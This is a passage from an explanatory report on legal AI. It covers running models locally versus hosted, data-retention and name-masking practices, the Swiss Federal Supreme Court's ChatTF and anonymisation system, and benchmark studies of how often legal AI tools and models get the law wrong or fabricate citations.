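
Real systems need somewhat more memory because the software uses some too. Even with the context added, the uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model fits on one 24-gigabyte desktop card. The larger model needs two 80-gigabyte data-centre cards at 16 bits but only one at 4 bits, which leaves room for three or four lawyers to have 50-page documents open at once.

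Compression to 4 bits, called quantisation, works by rounding the model's weights. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit number. The software divides the weights into small groups, stores a scale for each group and rounds each weight to the nearest step on its group's scale. Bonn used a refinement, activation-aware quantisation, which protects the weights that most affect the model's calculations.

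The hospital had little choice but to compress its model, DeepSeek-R1. The model has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte each, the weights would exceed the 640 gigabytes of memory on the server's eight cards. At 4 bits per parameter, they take about 336 gigabytes.

How much the rounding reduces quality depends on the model, the method and the task. The Bonn pilot did not measure this loss, because the radiologists never used the uncompressed model for comparison. Grötzner and Tippe found that compressed models with fewer than 20 billion parameters could not reliably spot details that reveal a person's identity, but either the models' small size or the compression could explain the failure. A firm can measure the loss for its own work by running the same public judgments through the compressed and original models, using a rented machine if its own is too small for the original.

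Speed matters too. Bonn's system typically began to answer after about three seconds and produced about 25 tokens a second, but it never had more than two requests at once in its busiest hour. Small models can be slow if they reason at length before answering. Even on a data-centre card, a model of 4 billion parameters tested by Alkiek and colleagues averaged 81 seconds per medical exam question when it reasoned first, compared with about 10 seconds when it answered directly.

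Hosted models are hard to beat on price for light use. Alkiek and colleagues, who are academic and industry researchers, put the price of a leading hosted model at $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. At that price, a 1,000-token summary would cost five cents, plus a charge for reading the document. A small firm is unlikely to write enough summaries to recover the cost of a server, so it will usually have to justify buying one on grounds of confidentiality.

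### Zero retention and private clouds

A firm that doesn't want to run its own server or leave logs with a provider can ask for zero data retention, but the terms have been unstable. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) lists legal firms among the customers that could not adopt the models as a result. Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after discussions with more than 100 business customers.

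The change was partial. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for Claude Fable 5.2. Zero retention was a temporary option for eligible customers, and Anthropic may withdraw it. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI also requires customers to get approval for zero retention, and it can exclude particular models for a particular customer after written notice. No provider can change the terms on which a firm keeps text on its own server.

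Both companies are now moving the safety log to the customer. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic had opened a public test of such a system by 25 November. The customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and pays for the storage. Anthropic's automated systems scan them for signs of misuse, but the company says its staff cannot read them. A law firm with "zero retention" at the provider can therefore still have a full record in its own account, which it has to protect and may have to produce in litigation.

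How much a private cloud tenancy protects depends on which model the firm runs in it. With an open-weight model, the cloud company is the only outside party. If the firm uses Claude Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic's 30-day retention default for its most capable models also applies. Anthropic's other models stay under the customer's existing retention terms.

Encrypted-hardware processing, or "confidential computing", is meant to prevent the cloud company from reading the firm's data. Special processors keep the contents of memory encrypted, so that the people who operate the machine cannot read them. The hardware also issues a signed statement of which software is running, which the firm's computer can check before sending anything. The firm still has to trust the chip maker and the software inside the protected area, which processes the text unencrypted and could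 log it. Encrypted storage, by contrast, protects a file only while nobody is using it.

### Stripping names before sending

Another approach is to remove the client's identity from a document before sending it to an outside model. In LegalGuardian, a program on the lawyer's machine finds names, addresses, case numbers and similar details and replaces each with a label such as PERSON_1. It keeps a list of the replacements, sends the masked text to the outside model and puts the real details back into the answer.

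Demir and colleagues tested this on 50 invented prompts of the kind an immigration lawyer might write, which together contained 460 details to hide. They compared GLiNER, a program built to recognise names and other identifying details, with Qwen2.5-14B, a general language model small enough to run locally. GLiNER found 88% of the details and Qwen 94%. The paper's headline scores of 93% and 97% are higher because they also reflect how well each program avoided masking harmless words. For confidentiality, the share found matters more, since one missed name can identify the client.

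People's names were among the hardest details to find. GLiNER missed 28% of them and Qwen missed 23%, so a lawyer would need to check the result before sending it. The test was also lenient, because Qwen had written the prompts it later searched and a local copy of the same model stood in for the outside service.

Even with every name removed, an asylum claim that gives a village, the date of an attack and the applicant's job may identify one person to anybody who reads the local news. Grötzner and Tippe used the UK data protection regulator's test of whether a "motivated intruder" with access to public sources could work out who someone is. On their test prompts, Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used masking tool, removed only 3.1% of the trade secrets that were apparent from context.

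The paper's own method has a language model reason about what an intruder could infer and rewrite the risky details in more general terms. It removed about 90% of those secrets, but the rewriting made the outside model's answer seriously worse for 18% of the prompts and somewhat less precise for another 15%. In one case, it replaced the name of the software but left the error code, so the advice was useless. Rewriting could cause the same problem for a legal question that depends on an exact date or contract clause.

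The method also needed a high-capacity model, which served as a stand-in for a future local one. Sending the unmasked text to a hosted model for cleaning would expose the information that masking is meant to protect. A firm that can run a strong enough model itself may find it simpler to give that model the original task.

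## Which courts and law firms run their own models, and what do they use them for?

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs open-weight models on its own machines and removes names from text before sending it to hosted ones. Staff can use the models to translate, summarise and rephrase, but the court's head of IT rules out using them for drafting. Judges in England and Wales, by contrast, have a hosted tool, and German justice ministries are developing a language model of their own. Law firms' practices are harder to determine because a tool that a firm calls its own may still run on a provider's machines.

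### A court that runs its own computers

According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the court has 40 judges and more than 170 clerks, and develops and operates its own IT environment. In 2024 it spent almost 115 million francs, of which just under 7%, or about 8 million, went to IT. That is nearly 40,000 francs for each judge and clerk. The IT spending covers all the court's computing, not just AI, but few small law firms have a comparable budget or staff who already write and run their own software.

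The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has used AI to check the anonymisation of its judgments since 2021. In 2025 it introduced ChatTF, an internal alternative to chatbots such as ChatGPT. "TF" stands for *Tribunal fédéral*, the court's French name. Some papers wrongly date ChatTF to 2021, the year the anonymisation check began.

### Checking anonymised judgments

Before AI, the court used rule-based software. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Gerichtsbarkeit* (Brunner, 2025) describes software from 2013 that searches for the parties' names as they appear in the case management system. Daniel Brunner is the court's head of IT, so he is describing his own department's work. If the system lists Anna Keller as a party, a rule can also search for "A. Keller". Rules are less effective at finding the names of the witness who saw her accident or the doctor who treated her, because neither is a party.

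The court therefore trained a model on 115,000 judgments, each in a version with names and a version without. The model learned from these pairs which kinds of words to replace. The court could not rent computing power from Google or Amazon for this because of data protection, so it bought two specialised processor cards.

Brunner reports results for an earlier model and its successor, Legal Swiss RoBERTa. Recall is the share of identifying details that the model finds, and precision is the share of its suggestions that are correct. The last two rows of the table apply those rates to a judgment with 50 identifying details.

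| | Earlier model | Legal Swiss RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 83.76% | 92.26% |
| Precision | 90.72% | 92.57% |
| Details missed, out of 50 | About 8 | About 4 |
| Harmless words flagged | About 4 | About 4 |

The newer model misses half as many details but would still rarely find all of them in a judgment by itself. If each detail had an independent 92.26% chance of being found, the model would find every one in about 2% of judgments with 50 details. Misses probably cluster in unusual cases, so the real share is likely higher.

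The model adds its suggestions to those from the older rules, and the audit office describes the model's role as quality assurance. A name the model misses is therefore published only if the rules and the person checking the judgment miss it too. Brunner gives no figure for how often that happens, though it is the one that matters most to the people named. He gave the same recall and precision in April 2025 and in 2026, so they show no recent improvement.

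Local models are well suited to anonymisation. RoBERTa-type models have at most a few hundred million parameters and fit easily on a desktop graphics card. They label words in an existing text instead of writing new text, so they cannot invent a case, although they can miss a name.

### How ChatTF handles a prompt

Users of ChatTF first choose a model. The internal models are open-weight. In 2025 they included Meta's Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi 3. *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court* (Brunner, 2026) lists Llama 3.3 and Apertus, which Swiss universities developed with the national supercomputing centre. ChatTF marks chats with internal models in green. The text in these chats stays inside the court, so users can enter a party's name or medical history unaltered.

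Grey marks a chat with a commercial model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. ChatTF helps the user replace sensitive details before sending the prompt, then restores them in the answer. For example, a clerk could ask ChatGPT to improve a paragraph about "Person A", and ChatTF would put the name Anna Keller back into the revised text. ChatTF is therefore a mixed system, and an outside provider receives text only when the clerk picks a commercial model.

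Brunner (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz am Bundesgericht*, sets out five rules for users:

1. Use ChatTF only for work.
2. Prefer the open models that run inside the court.
3. If a commercial model is necessary, do not give it personal data, internal or classified information, or information protected by contract.
4. Check whether results are accurate and complete, and compare them with other sources.
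5. Take responsibility for how you use the results. You cannot pass it on to the tool.

The third rule makes users responsible for what they send outside the court, with the software only assisting. That is sensible, because automatic masking fails too often to be trusted alone. Brunner does not say whether prompts go through the same anonymiser as judgments. If they do, and it performs equally well on them, about four of every 50 details that need masking would reach the provider unless the user noticed them. Prompts go out immediately, without the check that the court gives judgments before publishing them.

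Even perfect masking may not hide the identities of the parties to an appeal, because lower courts have already heard the case and newspapers have sometimes covered it. The CLOUD Act is one more reason for the court to prefer its internal models.

ChatTF can show answers from different models side by side, for example when a user wants a sentence corrected. A clerk can then see whether the hosted model is good enough to justify the extra care. If the text contains no sensitive details, the comparison doesn't compromise confidentiality.

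Users can also click a thumbs-up when an answer is correct. The court wants to use this feedback to specialise its AI, and it is valuable because it comes from people who know Swiss law. But the green chats can contain unmasked case material, so training on them carries the same risk as fine-tuning on client files. The feedback is also only reliable if users check the answers before approving them. If clerks approve answers because they read well, the court will be training its model to produce answers that sound right, whether or not they are.

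### Text from a language model, facts from a search engine

Brunner advises staff to use a search engine to find a specific piece of information, and a language model to produce a text, summary or translation. To show why, his slides include a passage that a model wrongly attributed to a decision. He also warns that the same question may get a different answer the next day.

The advice fits how these models work. A clerk who asks for a translation gives the model the source text and can check the result against it, but if the clerk asks which decision settled a point, the answer may be a guess. Even with the source text, a summary can omit an important fact, so the fourth rule still applies.

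The court has added semantic search, which finds cases by comparing the meaning of a question with the meaning of the documents. A clerk can ask for decisions about traffic accidents on snowy roads without guessing the exact words the judges used. The search only returns documents from the court's database, so it cannot make up a decision, though it can miss one or rank it badly.

Missing a decision is also serious. Brunner stresses recall, and says working in several languages adds complexity and lowers quality. A clerk searching in German needs to find the leading case even if the court wrote it in French. He also asks whether such a search counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, though Switzerland is not in the EU.

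Brunner lists mostly routine uses, including checking spelling, answering emails, turning dictated Swiss German into text in another language, and suggesting which department should take a case. The court's database also shows AI summaries of judgments that staff have not yet documented. For large numbers of similar cases, Brunner thinks standard wording, perhaps combined with a system of fixed rules, works much better than generative AI and is "guaranteed" free of hallucinations.

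Brunner's *Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen* also describes the court's plan to use a model to help staff index decisions by keyword and by the laws they apply. The court's roughly 100,000 hand-indexed decisions would give a model plenty of examples to learn from. An indexing error can keep a decision out of search results, but it doesn't put a false statement of law into a judgment.

Brunner's 2026 slides add the restriction "No Drafting!", which was not among the five rules of 2025. He places it beside warnings about the court's reputation and citizens' trust, but does not define drafting. The ban presumably covers judgments and not all writing, since the same slides list answering an email as a use.

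The boundary may be hard to keep. The 2025 list includes rephrasing text into indirect speech, which German-language judgments use to report the parties' arguments. A clerk who pastes a party's submission into ChatTF and copies the result into a judgment has used the tool to write part of that judgment. The ban makes most sense as a rule about the court's reasoning and its decision, which Brunner says a legal professional must always make.

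He also treats the same task differently depending on who will read the result. A summary that gives a judge a first idea of a case carries less risk than one the court publishes online. Nobody may use ChatTF without training.

### What the federal audit asked

The audit office published a summary of its report on ChatTF and the anonymisation check, number 25732, on 4 May 2026. The audit mainly examined whether AI made the court more efficient, but also whether the court's use of AI was trustworthy and whether other federal courts could benefit from working together. The summary gives no findings, so it is not evidence that ChatTF saves time or gives reliable answers.

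The Bundesgericht's *Geschäftsberichte der eidgenössischen Gerichte* (2026) reports that in 2025, the year the court introduced ChatTF, its decisions rose from 7,351 to 7,883 and the average length of a case fell from 195 days to 189. The court credits a reorganisation of its divisions that began in 2020 and does not mention AI. Measuring what ChatTF adds would require comparing similar work with and without it, and counting the time staff spend checking the results.

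An in-house system has high fixed costs. The Federal Patent Court received only 14 new cases in 2025 and spent about 1.5 million francs in total, so it could hardly justify a large server of its own. The Federal Administrative Court closed 8,242 cases, slightly more than the Supreme Court, and might be able to justify one.

Courts could spread the cost by sharing one system, but the court that ran it would become a provider to the others and hold their confidential text. The others might still accept this more easily than using an American company. The courts would need to agree on who could read the logs and how to keep an appeal judge from seeing a lower court's private notes on the same case.

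### A language model for Swiss law

The court also wants a model that performs better than Llama on Swiss law. The proposed Swiss Justice Base Model would be trained on court decisions, legislation and legal scholarship, in connection with the Swiss AI Initiative, a national research programme. Brunner showed what he called a very first version in June 2025.

Brunner argues for Swiss-built models partly because they would give independence from foreign companies, which he calls digital sovereignty. The court already has much of that independence, since a provider cannot withdraw a model whose weights the court has downloaded. Brunner also wants "intellectual sovereignty". He cites Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, who argues that a model absorbs a worldview from its training data and that social values differ between countries. If Switzerland wants models that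 it can study and monitor, and that meet its society's expectations, it has to build them.

For a court, the practical worry is that a model trained mostly on American text may answer a Swiss question with a foreign doctrine that Swiss law does not have. Training on more Swiss text should help with that, but it would help less with citations, because an obscure decision may still appear in the training text only once. Brunner gives no test results for the first version, so it is unknown how much it improves on Llama or Apertus.

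The computing power needed to train a model from scratch is a serious obstacle. By Brunner's figures, a 70-billion-parameter model takes more than 2,000 processors and about 3 million processor-hours, or roughly two months of continuous work. The two cards that the court bought for its anonymiser would need about 170 years, even if they were as fast and had enough memory. The later stage of training on questions and answers needs only eight processors, he says. Training an existing open model further on Swiss law would therefore be far more realistic, though the model would keep much of what it had learned elsewhere.

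### Other courts

Ministries in the German states of Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia are also working with university researchers on a generative language model for the justice system, known by its German initials, GSJ. One question is whether to train it on unpublished judgments. Software from Erlangen can partly anonymise them, but any identifying details it misses would become part of the training data.

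The E-Justice-Rat brings together Germany's federal and state governments on court technology. Its *Strategie für den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2025) aims to coordinate both buying and developing AI systems, so the German justice system has not committed to building all of them itself.

In Germany, the presidents of the higher regional courts in Celle and Stuttgart led a working group on AI (Oberlandesgerichte Celle und Stuttgart, 2026). One team examined the potential and difficulties of large language models in the courts, and another examined legal and ethical limits.

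The judiciary of England and Wales uses a hosted tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. It doesn't have to buy and maintain its own servers, but it depends on Microsoft to keep the text secure and honour the agreed terms. The Swiss court has more control but also more work. Users have to check the output in both systems.

Rules for court staff can treat local and hosted models alike. California, for example, requires courts that permit generative AI to adopt a policy on its use in either case.

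### Law firms

A law firm that builds its own suite of AI tools, as Hogan Lovells has, controls the interface, the prompts and perhaps the document search, but the underlying model may still be hosted by an outside provider. A firm described as having "in-house AI" therefore does not necessarily run its own model.

A client can ask which model the firm uses, whose hardware it runs on, and whether any requests go to another service. The last question is necessary because systems like ChatTF offer local and hosted models on the same screen. A firm could truthfully say that it runs its own model even if its lawyers send much of their work to a hosted one.

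The evidence discussed here includes no adoption figures, so it does not show how common local hosting is among law firms. To find out, researchers would have to ask firms where their models run and how much of their confidential work goes through them. A survey of only whether lawyers use AI would count a sole practitioner with a ChatGPT subscription alongside a firm with its own server.

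## How often do hosted models and legal research tools get the law wrong?

On a demanding test of American legal research in November 2026, the best hosted models gave fully correct answers to a little over half the questions. An answer could fail by leaving something out, so the other answers did not necessarily contain invented law. None of the public tests discussed here gives an error rate for the current Westlaw and Lexis tools. The often-quoted error rates of 17% to 33% come from tests of products that both companies have since replaced or rebuilt.

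### Why published rates differ so much

Studies differ in how they count a real case cited for the opposite of what the court held. Liu and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT fabricates citations, and they counted such a citation as sound because the case exists under that name. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, counted an answer containing one as a hallucination. Both choices are reasonable, but the two studies' percentages are not comparable as a result.

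Researchers also differ on whether to count answers or the claims within them. If ten answers contain ten claims each and five of the 100 claims are false, the error rate per claim is 5%. The rate per answer is 10% if all five are in one answer and 50% if they are in five different ones. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which covers the EU's data protection regulation and a civil code in French, is designed to measure both.

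Models answer legal questions much more accurately when they can look things up. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put the same 413 questions to 13 models with and without search tools. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, answered 42.9% fully correctly with the tools and 8.7% without them. Every model with tools did better than the best model without them.

Failure rates also depend on the choice of questions. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, built one test from American case-law problems that leading models could not solve even with web search, according to Legal Support Network's *Introducing BigLaw bench*. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses, but its failure rate would be a poor guide to how often models get routine work wrong.

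### One set of answers, two error rates

Changing only the records that researchers check citations against can change the result. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) asked four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro, 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program extracted the statute articles the models cited and looked for each one in a database built from Ukraine's national register of court decisions. If no decision in the database cited an article, the program counted the article as hallucinated.

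Ovcharov ran this check twice on the same answers, using versions of the database built about ten weeks apart.

| | Earlier database | Later database |
|---|---|---|
| Court decisions covered | About 33,000 | 58.5 million |
| Citations recorded | About 467,000 | 331 million |
| Models' citations counted as hallucinated | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |

A separate register of legislation showed that the later database gave the more accurate result. All 54 citations that the program had flagged using the earlier database named real articles. It flagged only four using the later one. Two of these had article numbers higher than the last article in the code they cited, and one named a real article that no decision in the database mentioned. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, which may have cited a repealed provision.

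The higher figures had seemed plausible, partly because they were close to what Magesh and colleagues found for American tools. An earlier version of Ovcharov's own paper relied on those figures.

All four models scored so close to 100% against the larger database that the test could not reliably rank them. The test also checks only whether a cited article exists, so a model could score perfectly by citing real articles that have nothing to do with the question.

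American studies face a similar risk, because a free database may not include every real case. Liu and colleagues guarded against this by checking citations in both Westlaw and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions run by a nonprofit.

### How the newest models perform

Legal Research Bench is the most current public test. It comes from Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed its questions, spending about four hours on each.

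One sample question is whether a Virginia haulage company can stop paying for two refrigerated trailers it leased from a finance company. Both trailers broke down, and the manufacturer went bankrupt without honouring its warranty. To answer correctly, a model has to find Virginia's statute on finance leases, classify this lease as one, and apply the rule that the customer generally has to keep paying even when the goods fail.

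The models can search the web and CourtListener, open pages and take up to three hours. Another model, GPT-5.4, then grades each answer against a list of requirements written by the attorneys, about nine on average. An answer passes only if it meets all of them and its sources check out. This standard is severe, since a model that met each requirement 95% of the time would meet all nine only about 63% of the time if its misses were independent.

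Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the live results page, reports scores on 208 questions that the company keeps private. These are some of the results as of 5 November:

| Model | Fully correct, out of 208 | Share | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 116 | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 115 | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 115 | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
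| Claude Fable 5.1 | 115 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 48.1% | $21.61 | 77 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 43.8% | $2.82 | 12 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 39.4% | $10.58 | 25 minutes |

The top four models scored within one question of each other, which is far too close to call a winner. The November leader's improvement over Claude Opus 4.8 is more meaningful, at 25 more correct answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had led the 13 models in the original paper, all released between February and June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score shows that a newer model is not always better at legal research, so a firm that lets its provider switch models automatically could end up with worse research.

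An answer can fail without misstating the law, so a score of 56% does not mean that 44% of the answers contained false law. In the original paper, the three best models earned 83% to 86% of the available points but passed only about 40% of the questions. About 41% of all failed answers missed at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, which include the central legal conclusion. Many of the rest lacked a particular statute or controlling case. Of all answers, 4.3% met every requirement but failed because a web address was invalid or did not lead to the cited authority.

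An answer that states the general rule correctly but omits the exception that applies to the client is wrong for that client. The omission is hard to notice because every statement in the answer is true.

The grading adds some uncertainty. Drozdov and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's grades with those of three attorneys on 45 answers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority's pass-or-fail verdict 86.7% of the time, close to the attorneys' own rate of 87.9%. Some of its verdicts are therefore probably wrong, but there is little sign that it is much harsher or more lenient than a lawyer.

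Scores varied widely by subject, averaging 48.8% for health law and 15.9% for family law across all the models on the November table, though the family-law figure comes from only 22 questions. Drozdov and colleagues found that models did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities, passing 20.4% of those questions and 29.9% of the others. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average, which is surprising because lawyers often worry that models will cite outdated cases.

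More searching did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps of any model in the paper, about 12 per question. Kimi K2.6 took nearly 100 and passed only 15.5% of the questions. Drozdov and colleagues observed that the stronger models spent more effort reading and checking sources, while weaker ones kept running new searches.

### What is known about today's commercial tools

The models in Legal Research Bench do not have access to the Westlaw or Lexis databases, so a product with that access might do better. Vals AI's October 2025 report, *VLAIR*, is the closest thing to a public test of that idea. It compared three specialist legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT on about 200 American research questions, most of them contributed by large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them.

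ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, and the specialist products scored between 78% and 81%. The specialist products scored six points higher on average for citing valid and relevant sources. That may matter more than a small difference in accuracy to a lawyer who has to open every source anyway.

A group of lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the products, a result LawSites reported in *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI notes that the lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have left out points the graders were looking for, and this may explain part of the gap. The lawyers did better than the products on four of the ten types of question. The questions also told the products which jurisdiction to search, which removed one possible source of error.

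The report's main weakness is the absence of all the market leaders, which Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication. A vendor that expects a poor result can therefore keep it from being published, though vendors may have other reasons for not taking part.

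An earlier Vals report, from February 2025, did cover Harvey and CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) lists the report's seven tasks, which included summarising documents and comparing contract changes but not researching case law. LexisNexis withdrew its tool from the report.

Thomson Reuters has since published its own results. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test of CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. CoCounsel finished each in under eight minutes, and attorneys preferred its work to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of the tasks.

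This is impressive if the reference answers were good, but the article gives no error rate and no scores for competing products. Alexander is the company's vice-president for CoCounsel's reliability. The article acknowledges that the most dangerous errors can be accurate-sounding statements that cite real cases which do not support them. This is close to the definition of hallucination that Thomson Reuters disputed two years earlier.

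### The 2024 tests of Lexis and Westlaw

The first large studies tested general-purpose models answering from memory. Matthew Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that these models hallucinated on between 58% and 82% of legal queries, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 answers from one part of that study, which asked models to state a case's main holding given its citation. They could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination. The 300 answers may not have been typical, but the result is consistent with the wider evidence that these models could supply little reliable information about individual cases.

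Legal publishers said that retrieval largely fixed this. Magesh and colleagues tested that claim with 202 queries, which they registered publicly before running them so that they could not pick the ones that embarrassed the tools:

- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers;
- 70 questions about a particular jurisdiction or recent changes in the law;
- 22 questions that assumed something false;
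- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

Each answer was scored by hand. An answer was a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It was incomplete if the tool refused to answer, answered a different question, or gave no source. It was accurate only if it was correct and properly supported.

| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
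|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 22 March–22 April | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 22 March–22 April | 19% | 62% | Over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 23–27 May | 42% | 25% | 33% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI look similar in the last column only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to answer. When the tools did answer, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI, according to LawSites. Westlaw's tool gave longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each contained more statements that could be false.

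Few of the errors involved invented cases. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI returned a real decision by another judge. The citation fit LexisNexis's advertised claim of "hallucination-free" linked citations only in the narrowest sense, that the link led to a real case.

Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the tool was designed to hide citations to overruled decisions but keep the text that relied on them. If so, a lawyer checking the answer would have had no citation to follow for the claim most likely to be wrong.

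They also found that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool misread relevant documents it had found. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), by contrast, attributes most hallucinations to failures of retrieval. It tests several search models with several writing models in every combination, so that it can trace an error to one or the other. If both findings are right, better search would help most tools, but some would still misread the documents it found.

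#### The companies' replies

The first version of the study did not test Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access, so the researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of how-to guides and checklists. Critics called the comparison with Lexis+ AI unfair, and Thomson Reuters said the product was not intended for this kind of legal research.

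That objection was fair, but when the company provided access to AI-Assisted Research, the tool it had recommended, the hallucination rate was 33%, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024).

Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), the company tested the kinds of questions its customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company used "hallucination" to mean fabrication, which it said it rarely saw, and said that inaccurate statements often appeared alongside the right answer.

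These differences could explain some of the gap between 90% and 42%. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not present their rate as the average for everyday use. They also counted incomplete answers as not accurate, which lowered Westlaw's score by 25 points. Outsiders cannot work out how much of the gap remains unexplained, because the company's reply included no questions or graded answers.

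LexisNexis said that its own analysis found far fewer hallucinations and that the researchers had defined them more broadly. It also said that an upgrade in late April 2024 addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing its tool by then, so their figure does not apply to the upgraded version.

Both companies' products have changed much more since. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and that CoCounsel took over on the Westlaw side in August 2025. In 2026, Thomson Reuters opened early access to a completely rebuilt version of CoCounsel, marketed for its verification, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The 2024 rates are therefore poor estimates for current products, but they remain good evidence that retrieval alone did not prevent errors. A federal appeals court also found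 false quotations in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, which suggests that the problem outlasted the products tested.

### Fabricated citations in ChatGPT's drafts

Liu and colleagues measured fabricated case citations, a narrower category than wrong answers. They gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found fabricated citations. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations.

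| Model | Citations fabricated |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 models | About 25% |
| Best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, from late 2025 | 6.57% |

The rise in fabrication from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is too large to attribute to chance, and it undermines the assumption that each new model will fabricate less than the last. OpenAI has since released several newer generations, and the rise does not show that these have become worse.

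The models after GPT-3.5 also cited less famous cases. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from later decisions, compared with as few as 105 for GPT-4o. This shift does not explain why fabrication rose after GPT-4o, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases. A lesser-known case can be more useful to a lawyer than a landmark if it is closer to the client's facts.

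All these rates are lower bounds on citation errors, because they exclude real cases cited for points they do not support. The 2024 tests of Lexis and Westlaw suggest that such errors can be common even when almost every cited case is real.

Newer models also put more citations in each document, so there is more to check even if the error rate stays the same. If each citation's risk of being fabricated is independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one fabrication at GPT-4o's best rate. With 20 citations, the chance is about 22% at that rate and about 74% at GPT-5.1's rate.

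A lawyer cannot tell from the text which of the 20 citations is false, so the lawyer has to check them all, and the obscure ones take longer. If the lawyer doesn't, the opponent and the judge have to. A firm that saves two hours on drafting could easily spend much of that time checking cases it would not otherwise have cited.

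## Are local models less reliable than hosted ones?

The models that a law firm can run on its own hardware are usually less reliable on legal questions than the best hosted ones, because firms cannot download the leading closed models and the largest open-weight ones need more memory than most firms have. The same weights with the same settings work equally well in an office and in a data centre. The gap between local and hosted models is widest when a model answers from memory, narrower when it searches, and sometimes absent when the lawyer supplies the document.

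### A test of 33 models on Thai law

The most detailed comparison comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 13 proprietary models and 20 open-weight ones on 500 legal questions drawn from decisions of three Thai courts in 17 areas of law. Each question gives the facts of a case and asks for the outcome, the reasoning and the statute sections that apply. The court's decision is the answer key.

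One case of this kind concerned a woman who died without a spouse, children or living parents. Her sister claimed the old-age lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute's list of eligible relatives did not include sisters.

Each model answered the questions in three ways:

1. from memory;
2. with a tool that searches Thai statutes as they stood on the date of the decision, which the model could use as often as it liked or not at all;
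3. with the sections the court relied on already in the prompt.

Three AI models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use, and the middle grade counted. The right outcome with good reasoning earns 7 or 8, and a wrong outcome never earns more than 4. These are some of the results as of 13 November 2026:

| Model | Weights | From memory | With search | Right sections supplied |
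|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 |
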